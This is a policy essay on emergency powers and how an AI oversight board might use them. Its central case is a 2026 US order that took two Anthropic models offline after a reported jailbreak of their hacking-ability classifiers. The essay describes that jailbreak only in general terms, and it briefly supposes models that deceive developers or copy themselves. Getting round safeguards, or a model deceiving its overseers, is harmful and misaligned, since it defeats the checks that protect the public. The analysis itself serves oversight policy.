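The boards that acted quickly had plans for the event they faced. The FDIC has closed hundreds of banks since 2008, often on a Friday so that a buyer can open the branches on Monday. The Single Resolution Board had adopted a plan for Banco Popular six months before the bank failed. The Board used a different method from the planned one, but its staff already knew the bank. The Federal Reserve's first programmes of March 2020 were largely copies of ones it had run in 2008.

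The boards that acted quickly also had permanent staff, information about the companies involved, and a short list of possible actions. A bank regulator can close a bank, sell it, guarantee its deposits or lend to it, and its examiners already have much of the bank's financial data. Its board members can therefore spend a weekend choosing among these options instead of devising them.

In 1979 the NRC had a permanent staff and legal power over the plant, but little else on this list. According to the Kemeny Commission, it had given emergency planning a low priority, in part because it trusted the reactors' safety systems and did not want to alarm the public. The same five commissioners might have done no better in another similar accident without better plans and telephone lines.

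In 2020 the same Federal Reserve governors acted quickly on a familiar programme and slowly on a new one. Lending to securities dealers, which the Federal Reserve had done in 2008, restarted within days of the announcement. The Main Street programme, which lent to medium-sized businesses and had no recent model, did not open fully until July, more than three months after it was announced. Part of that delay came from the work of administering thousands of loans, which a stop order does not involve. Still, a board's speed in a familiar emergency is a poor guide to its speed in a new one.

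### Whether an AI board would be as fast

Some AI emergencies, such as break-ins by agents during cyber tests, are becoming familiar. An AI board could write a plan for these now, listing whom to call, what to ask and which orders it could issue, and rehearse it with the companies. The board would still get less practice than the FDIC, and drills teach people less about what a real incident looks like than a hundred real ones do.

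A model that deceives its developers about its aims, or copies itself unexpectedly, would be more like Three Mile Island, because the evidence would be incomplete and the experts would disagree. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, but stopping a model that runs only on its developer's computers usually ends the danger it poses, so an AI board's members can order a pause before they understand what went wrong.

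Hendrie's advice to stay indoors is a better guide to such cases than the staff's call to evacuate. It caused little disruption, people could stop following it after an hour, and it gave the commission time to get better measurements. An AI board facing something it does not understand could likewise start with the narrowest order available.

The AI board's greatest weakness would be its lack of information. Bank examiners can study a bank for years before it fails, but no American regulator has similar access to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Regulators decided what to do for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in less time than that, so a board that depended on such reports could take longer to learn of an incident than the bank regulators took to reach their decision. A legislature could reduce this delay by requiring companies to report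 incidents immediately by telephone.

Banks and markets close on Friday, which gives regulators until Monday to decide. AI agents keep running through the weekend, so an AI board would have about that much time only if its duty officer ordered a pause.

An AI company might also fight the order, which neither failing bank could do for long. Banco Popular's own directors reported that it was likely to fail, and a run had already left Silicon Valley Bank unable to continue operating. A profitable AI company that thinks the board has misread a test has good reason to argue and delay. The SEC's trading suspensions are a useful model because they don't depend on the company's cooperation. They bind the exchanges and brokers that would otherwise trade its shares. Orders to cloud companies would give an AI board the same advantage.

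## Whether emergency powers have ended when the emergency did

The SEC's short-selling ban ended when its time limit ran out. A US president's emergency powers also expire, but the president can extend them unilaterally each year. Almost fifty years of declarations are therefore a good test of the prediction that officials will keep emergency powers after the danger has passed.

### How the National Emergencies Act works

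In the 1970s, congressional investigators discovered that at least one declared emergency had been in force in the United States for over four decades (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). President Truman's Korean War proclamation was still in force two decades after the armistice. According to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*, a Senate committee identified 470 powers that Congress had given presidents in successive crises and never taken back. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end the old emergencies and control new ones.

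A president declares an emergency by issuing an order or proclamation that names the statutes whose powers he or she intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency. It also does not list the powers, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out. They are scattered through more than a hundred other laws, including one on dumping garbage at sea.

A US national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary and sends it to Congress. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency. Any member can propose a resolution to end it, and committees cannot block the resolution just by failing to act on it.

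The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, when it held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure and presenting it to the president. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

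In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of what he wanted. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

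### How many emergencies are in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 24, 2026, with their renewals and endings. Sorting them gives these totals:

| Status in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| In force (a president declared or renewed it within the past year) | 47 |
| A president ended it | 32 |
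| It lapsed because no president renewed it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Unclear (over a year old, with no renewal or ending listed) | 6 |

The Preamble gives almost the same figure, 48 in force. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported 30 in February 2019, so the number has grown by more than half in about seven years.

Of the 47 emergencies in force, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest, which President Carter declared over the American hostages in Iran, was still in force even though the hostages came home in January 1981. Renewals attract little attention. On a Thursday in early November 2026, the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, and the Congressional Record printed four more renewals, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*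 (2026).

These figures are weaker evidence of pretext than they look. Nearly all the long emergencies support sanctions, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president freeze foreign assets only after declaring an emergency. The dispute with Iran, for example, continued after the hostages came home. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions. Congress could have written permanent sanctions laws instead. Declaring an emergency has become a legal formality for a policy that both branches support.

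But long emergencies show that yearly renewal is a weak test of whether the danger continues. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and presidents have kept renewing it since.

Emergency declarations have also become more common. A New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025. President Trump declared eight in the first 100 days of his second term. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) finds that in one year Trump also issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency. Diamond counted every order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", a crude measure, but the gap is too large for the method alone to explain.

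### Tariffs without the trade commission

In February 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and put tariffs on almost every country.

US trade law already had slower procedures for imposing tariffs. Under Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, the president can impose tariffs to protect an industry only after the International Trade Commission, a board of six members from both parties, investigates and finds that imports are causing serious injury. The commission has about six months to hold hearings, vote and report, and the tariffs can last eight years at most. Other trade laws require an investigation by an executive agency, but IEEPA requires no investigation.

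The trade deficit seems like a problem that could have waited six months for an investigation, though a president might reasonably argue that an immediate tariff puts pressure on a foreign government and an investigation does not. The United States has imported more goods than it exported every year since the 1970s, and Trump called the deficits "Large and Persistent" in the title of his April order. A week after announcing those tariffs, he suspended many of them for 90 days.

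Importers sued, and the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on May 28, 2025, less than two months after the April order. An appeals court then let the government keep collecting them during the appeal. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The majority reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

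By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and it imposed replacement tariffs within hours. The replacements relied on Section 122 of the Trade Act, which caps such tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The power the administration had used before had no fixed end.

The Court ruled on what the president could do in an emergency and did not decide whether one existed, a question judges usually avoid. On March 24, a month after losing the case, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. Diamond notes that judges often treat a declaration as a political matter, and that nearly 100 emergency provisions require only a declaration. If Congress wrote an AI emergency power in that form, a court would have almost nothing to check.

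### Power plants that may not close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run when a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or a similar cause creates an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time.

Grid operators used to ask for most of these orders, and the orders ended quickly. In February 2021, during a winter storm, the Texas grid operator requested an order letting plants exceed their pollution limits. The department granted it the same day, and it lasted less than a week.

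Consumers Energy planned to close the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan at the end of May 2025, and state regulators had approved the plan. Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an emergency order to keep the plant open. He has renewed the order every 90 days since, and the seventh order runs to February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). Each order is limited to 90 days, but by then they will have been in force for about 21 months in total.

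The state's chief utility regulator, Dan Scripps, said in 2025 that the region had no energy emergency and that neither the grid operator, the company nor the state had asked for the order. But PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and all or part of twelve other states, supported a similar order in May 2025 that kept the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia open, because PJM was worried about future shortages.

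Wright says Campbell is needed to prevent blackouts. Caution is reasonable because a closed plant is hard to reopen, while an order to keep it running can end at any time. That argument justifies one order while experts study the risk, and perhaps a second, but it weakens with each renewal because the department could have used the time to take the question to regulators through the ordinary process. Environmental groups say the plant costs families in the Midwest more than $600,000 a day and that there is no evidence it has ever prevented an outage (Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

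The administration declared a national energy emergency on the day Trump took office, citing insufficient generation, and renewed it a year later without further explanation. Meanwhile, Diamond reports, the president's hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity. Concern about an electricity shortage would not have been a reason to oppose that capacity.

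In September 2026, 16 months after the first order, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the department had exceeded its authority at Campbell. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued the seventh order in November. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. News reports described the department as defying the court, although this court's rulings normally take effect only after it has dealt with a request for rehearing.

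The 90-day limit made the Section 202(c) orders harder to stop in court, because each one expired long before a court could rule on it and a new one took its place. The SEC's trading suspensions followed the same pattern before *SEC v. Sloan*. Congress has not banned consecutive orders under Section 202(c).

### Evidence from other countries

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They measured erosion using expert ratings of each country's democratic institutions.

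That is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the starting risk. If a democracy had a hypothetical 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, the chance would rise to 7% under an emergency, and most democracies would still survive the emergency.

The study cannot show that the emergencies caused the decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic collapse, any of which can damage a democracy without emergency powers. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as a first step, in which case the plan causes both the emergency and the decline. Statistical controls can account for measured factors such as income, but not for a leader's intentions. The ratings may also record temporary measures as decline, because a government that bans protests during an emergency may lose points for the ban even if it lifts it a month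 later.

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether a constitution's design matters. They built an index of the extra power a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, using features such as who may declare one and who must approve the declaration. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions.

In *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect*, Bjørnskov and Voigt examined deaths in natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution's emergency provisions gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. The pattern was worse where declaring an emergency was easier. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

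Weak institutions could also explain the result, since a country that has them might both give its executive sweeping powers and build poor hospitals and roads. Constitutions rarely change, so the comparison is mostly between countries that differ in many other ways. Still, the result counts against the simple claim that more emergency power means a better response.

Neither project studied an order against a single company or machine. Unlike a national state of emergency, a two-day order to isolate some servers cannot suspend elections or free speech for everyone. The findings apply best to a broad emergency power over AI that would let an executive control which models the public may use.

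### Emergencies that ended

Presidents have also ended some emergencies when they should have. President Reagan declared one over apartheid South Africa in 1985, and President George H. W. Bush ended it in 1991 as the South African government was repealing its apartheid laws. President Obama ended the emergency over Burma in 2016. After the army seized power there in February 2021, President Biden declared a new one within ten days. A president who gives up emergency powers can therefore regain them within days, which weakens a common reason for keeping old emergencies in force.

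Some emergency powers ended because a deadline passed. Obama declared an emergency over the H1N1 influenza pandemic in October 2009, and it expired a year later because he did not renew it. The National Emergencies Act's one-year limit works when nobody has much reason to keep the power.

Congress has twice hastened the end of emergency powers. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended a law that sets minimum wages on federal construction projects in the damaged area. Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, used the National Emergencies Act's fast procedure to force a vote on the suspension, and Bush revoked it after 56 days, before the vote took place. A simple majority could not have overridden a veto, but members of Bush's own party opposed the suspension, and revoking it spared him an embarrassing vote.

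The COVID-19 emergency, which Trump declared on March 13, 2020, is the only one of the 91 that Congress has ended. Biden had already announced that he would end it on May 11, 2023, but Congress passed a joint resolution to end it immediately. He opposed the resolution but signed it on April 10, ending an emergency of more than three years about a month sooner than he had planned. Biden had earlier used the emergency to justify a plan to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans, which the Supreme Court later blocked.

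The Federal Reserve's pandemic lending ended sooner. The programmes had end dates, and the Federal Reserve needed the Treasury secretary's consent to extend them. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend those that relied on money from that spring's relief law, although the Federal Reserve said it would have preferred to keep them all. Those programmes stopped buying new assets and loans around the end of the year, and the rest closed by the end of July 2021. The lending programme that the Federal Reserve opened when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 stopped making new loans a year later, as announced.

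The Federal Reserve's rules require it to charge more for these emergency loans than borrowers would pay in normal markets. Most borrowers therefore left once markets recovered, which helped end the programmes. Paying an AI company for each day a stop order lasts beyond the first week would likewise give officials a reason to end it, though they might then hesitate over a necessary order.

### Which limits worked

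| Limit | Where it helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date that the executive can extend alone | The H1N1 emergency lapsed | 24 national emergencies are over ten years old; seven orders for Campbell |
| Someone else must agree to an extension | The Treasury ended some Federal Reserve lending | The French parliament approved every extension from 2015 to 2017 |
| Legislators can vote to end it | Katrina, COVID-19 | The border emergency survived a majority vote in both chambers |
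| Court review | The Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs | The courts took more than a year to stop the tariffs, and Campbell is still open |
| Reports to the legislature | No clear case | Presidents report and renew |

Reporting duties seem weakest when no other check accompanies them. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to report emergency spending to Congress regularly, but none of the endings described above resulted from such a report. Reports still matter as evidence for people who can act on them, such as a judge or an opposition party.

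An expiry date works if the person who wants the power must persuade someone else to continue it. The Treasury had no stake in continuing the Federal Reserve's programmes, so it could realistically refuse. A legislature is a less reliable check when the public is frightened. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France's National Assembly approved the first extension of the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, well above the 80% that Ackerman's escalator would eventually require. Parliament extended the emergency six times in all. Just before the emergency ended in November 2017, Parliament moved several of the powers into ordinary law, so they outlasted it.

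Courts were most effective when the legal question was precise. Judges could decide whether "regulate" includes "tax" without secret evidence, but they have rarely asked whether a declared emergency is real. They were also slow, and while refunds can compensate importers after about a year, no ruling could recall an AI model released under an override.

The people who pay for an emergency order can also be too scattered to challenge it effectively. Millions of electricity customers share the cost of the Campbell plant, so no single household has much reason to hire a lawyer. Environmental groups and the state brought the challenge instead. People harmed by an AI override would be in a similar position, so a statute could name who is entitled to challenge one, such as state attorneys general or a dissenting board member.

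Several groups want national emergencies to end by default. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end each one after 30 days unless Congress approved it. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the bill has support from the left and right. It cleared committees in December 2024, but nobody had reintroduced it when the group wrote. Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver made a similar proposal in November 2026, with short expiry periods and closer court review (EconoTimes, *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026).

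Diamond expects any such bill to fail for now, because Trump would almost certainly veto it. Congress has more leverage when it first creates an emergency power, because a president who wants the power has to accept its limits.

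## What the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows

Officials can sometimes act fast without a new emergency power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two frontier models offline about a day after hearing that one of them was unsafe, using export rules that it had mostly applied to chips bound for China. The US government has done this only once, so the case is the best evidence of how quick executive action against a frontier model works.

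### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 was for vetted cyber-defenders and had fewer safeguards. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

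Most of the dates below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are Washington time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, night | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that its researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
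| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Officials had little reason to be surprised, since they had spent part of Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 altogether.

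The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the government talked to Anthropic for hours before giving up. The source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. caller gave no details of the threat. The disagreement matters because the government's main complaint is that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, and the company could refuse only if it knew what the problem was. By Friday evening, Anthropic had at least reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak.

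### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarised it three days after the order. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

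Other evidence supports this account. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability, so a hole in them could matter far more than a similar hole in a weaker model's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that officials may have feared a group linked to China would use the jailbreak, though this rests on anonymous sources.

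In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

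Anthropic later tested weaker models on the findings in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. On the Sunday after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

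Anthropic has the better evidence about the flaw that Amazon reported. If a small, older model can produce the same results, keeping Fable 5 from attackers does little good. But Anthropic chose and ran those tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake. Its account also became less reassuring over time, since the June 12 statement did not mention the exploit code. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Officials can fairly say that a fix was available and that the order produced it.

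Nobody could have known on Friday night whether more work on the same technique would unlock the model's full hacking ability. That uncertainty is a decent reason to stop a model for a day or two while engineers investigate, but a poor reason to stop it for 18 days.

### An export rule used as an emergency power

An is-informed letter privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. It takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before writing a public rule.

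The department can send such an order without the president declaring an emergency, so the June order avoided even the weak limits of the National Emergencies Act. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act would close this route only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might end up with the military intelligence services of certain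 countries, including China and Russia.

Rozenshtein thought this legal basis plausible, but it has several weak points. The most basic is that letting somebody use a model may not export anything. A customer in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department's export bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and it was still pending in June. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department did not yet have this power, though it is weaker evidence than Congress's rejection of the seizure power that Truman claimed.

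The government could answer that access to a model can amount to acquiring it. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Export rules on releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States do not cover a program's compiled code, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the rules should then cover access to a model because someone might distill it. Rozenshtein raises another theory, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology when they would help someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter covered the models, not particular answers.

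The regulation on military intelligence also concerns listed countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the stated risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

The department also followed little procedure. On June 18 two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 law, what tests it had relied on, and who would decide when to restore access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that is-informed letters do not require such review (S&P Global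 (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal say in the largest restriction the government had ever placed on an AI company.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on June 23, before Congress had made much progress. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

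### Speed, scope and duration

Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. Less than a day is fast for any government, but it is about as long as the 24-hour board vote that supporters of executive action consider too slow, and far longer than the ninety minutes a duty officer took in the hypothetical hospital case. Negotiation took up part of the day, and a board would also have needed to negotiate.

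The speed of the order left little time for checking. Kessler denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation. He said such evaluations are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the office best placed to judge the danger was not alarmed, at least after it had tested the safeguards.

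The order was too broad. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so it created no new danger in Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model's hacking abilities, but the order cut them off too. It also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models they might have been needed to fix, until the letter of June 26 restored their access to Mythos 5. The order was also too narrow, because an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

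The order also had no end date. Lutnick required licences "until further notice" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026) and gave no conditions for lifting the requirement. At the invented cost of $4 million an hour used earlier, a mistaken stop of 18 days would cost about $1.7 billion, compared with about $190 million for 48 hours.

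The government eased the order with conditions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. Before he fully lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity, help develop standards for future models, and give the government more early access to new models and a significant share of computing power for testing and research. Anthropic presents some of these commitments as its own proposals and says it welcomes them. They may well be good policy, but most had little to do with Amazon's jailbreak, and Anthropic made them while its main product was offline.

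### Was it a pretext?

Lutnick's order does badly on the four tests for pretext, though the government has a reply to most of the failures.

Only Anthropic received a letter. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the threshold set by Mythos. That distinction is reasonable if the concern was the underlying model rather than the particular flaw, but it does not explain why results that GPT-5.5 could reproduce counted as evidence only against Fable 5. The question is more pressing because Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

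Some evidence suggests that the government would have treated another company similarly. On June 25, less than two weeks after the letter, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to mean that Anthropic was not a special case. This only partly supports that conclusion, because OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after launch, with a threat of criminal penalties.

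The stated reasons were vague and shifted. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts about how it might happen. Sacks cited the jailbreak, and an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. These reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak could help a foreign intelligence service. But Lutnick never made a public claim specific enough for an outsider to check.

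The order failed the end-date requirement and only partly fitted the danger. Removing Fable 5 stopped the jailbreak, but removing Mythos 5 did nothing against it. Lutnick partly corrected that mistake after two weeks.

None of this proves bad faith. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a hostile account, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no choice but to issue one-off private orders. But an honest overreaction and an act of revenge would have left much the same public record. The government could have cleared itself of suspicion by publishing its evidence, but it chose not to.

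### Voluntary review after the order

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the process may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

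GPT-5.6 was the first test of how voluntary this would be. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release it only to partners the government approved, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default (RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026)). CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI launched it to the public on July 9, about two weeks late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration lifting its restrictions, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

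Critics on the left and right call this a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created one, but that companies now know what happens if they refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view in June. So did Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who complained to Semafor of a regime run "behind closed doors". Even Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that restricting the best American models would undercut the strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

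Supporters answer that the arrangement formalises what companies already did. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, compares it with OpenAI's programme to give trusted defenders early access, and says it helps the government protect infrastructure. Anthropic had also asked for a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it set out in a statute. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but raises the concern that a process run at the White House's discretion will become permanent.

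Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory preclearance without a statutory basis. That may be right, but a company would first have to risk losing its main product, as Anthropic did, and few will take that risk. The order ended after 18 days but still influences what other companies do.

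The government finished the framework in early August and briefed selected firms, but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and does not restrict open models once they are released. Companies left out of the briefing do not know the capability thresholds or how to become a "trusted partner" with early access. In the Center for American Progress's hypothetical example of the danger, an administration secretly names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. In October, the same writer, Conner (2026), was still asking which models the framework covers and who has seen it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

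*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). At the end of October, the White House cyber office withheld another 30 records in full despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of tests could help a developer or an attacker get around them. That risk does not explain hiding who may apply for access or which official makes the decision.

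### What a duty officer could have done that weekend

If Congress had already created an AI oversight board with the emergency powers described earlier, and Amazon had called the board's duty officer on Thursday night, the officer's engineers could have tried Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and then on rival models. Each trial meant asking a model to examine some code, so the engineers might have learned by Friday morning what Anthropic reported on June 30. They could also have checked whether anyone else had used the technique since Tuesday, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

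With a second member's agreement, the duty officer could then have ordered a narrow restriction for 48 hours. Anthropic now passes requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to the weaker Opus 4.8. The order could have sent every request to look for software flaws to Opus 4.8 too, until the engineers understood the jailbreak. Hundreds of millions of people would have kept the rest of the service, and the defenders would have kept Mythos 5. If the engineers had found something worse, three members acting unanimously could have suspended Fable 5 for the weekend.

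The full board could have met on Sunday and heard from Amazon, Anthropic and the security agencies. Outside experts were also available, since more than 80 signed their letter that day. The board would then have published its vote and the conditions for ending any restriction. The board could have sent OpenAI the same order if GPT-5.5 had posed the same danger.

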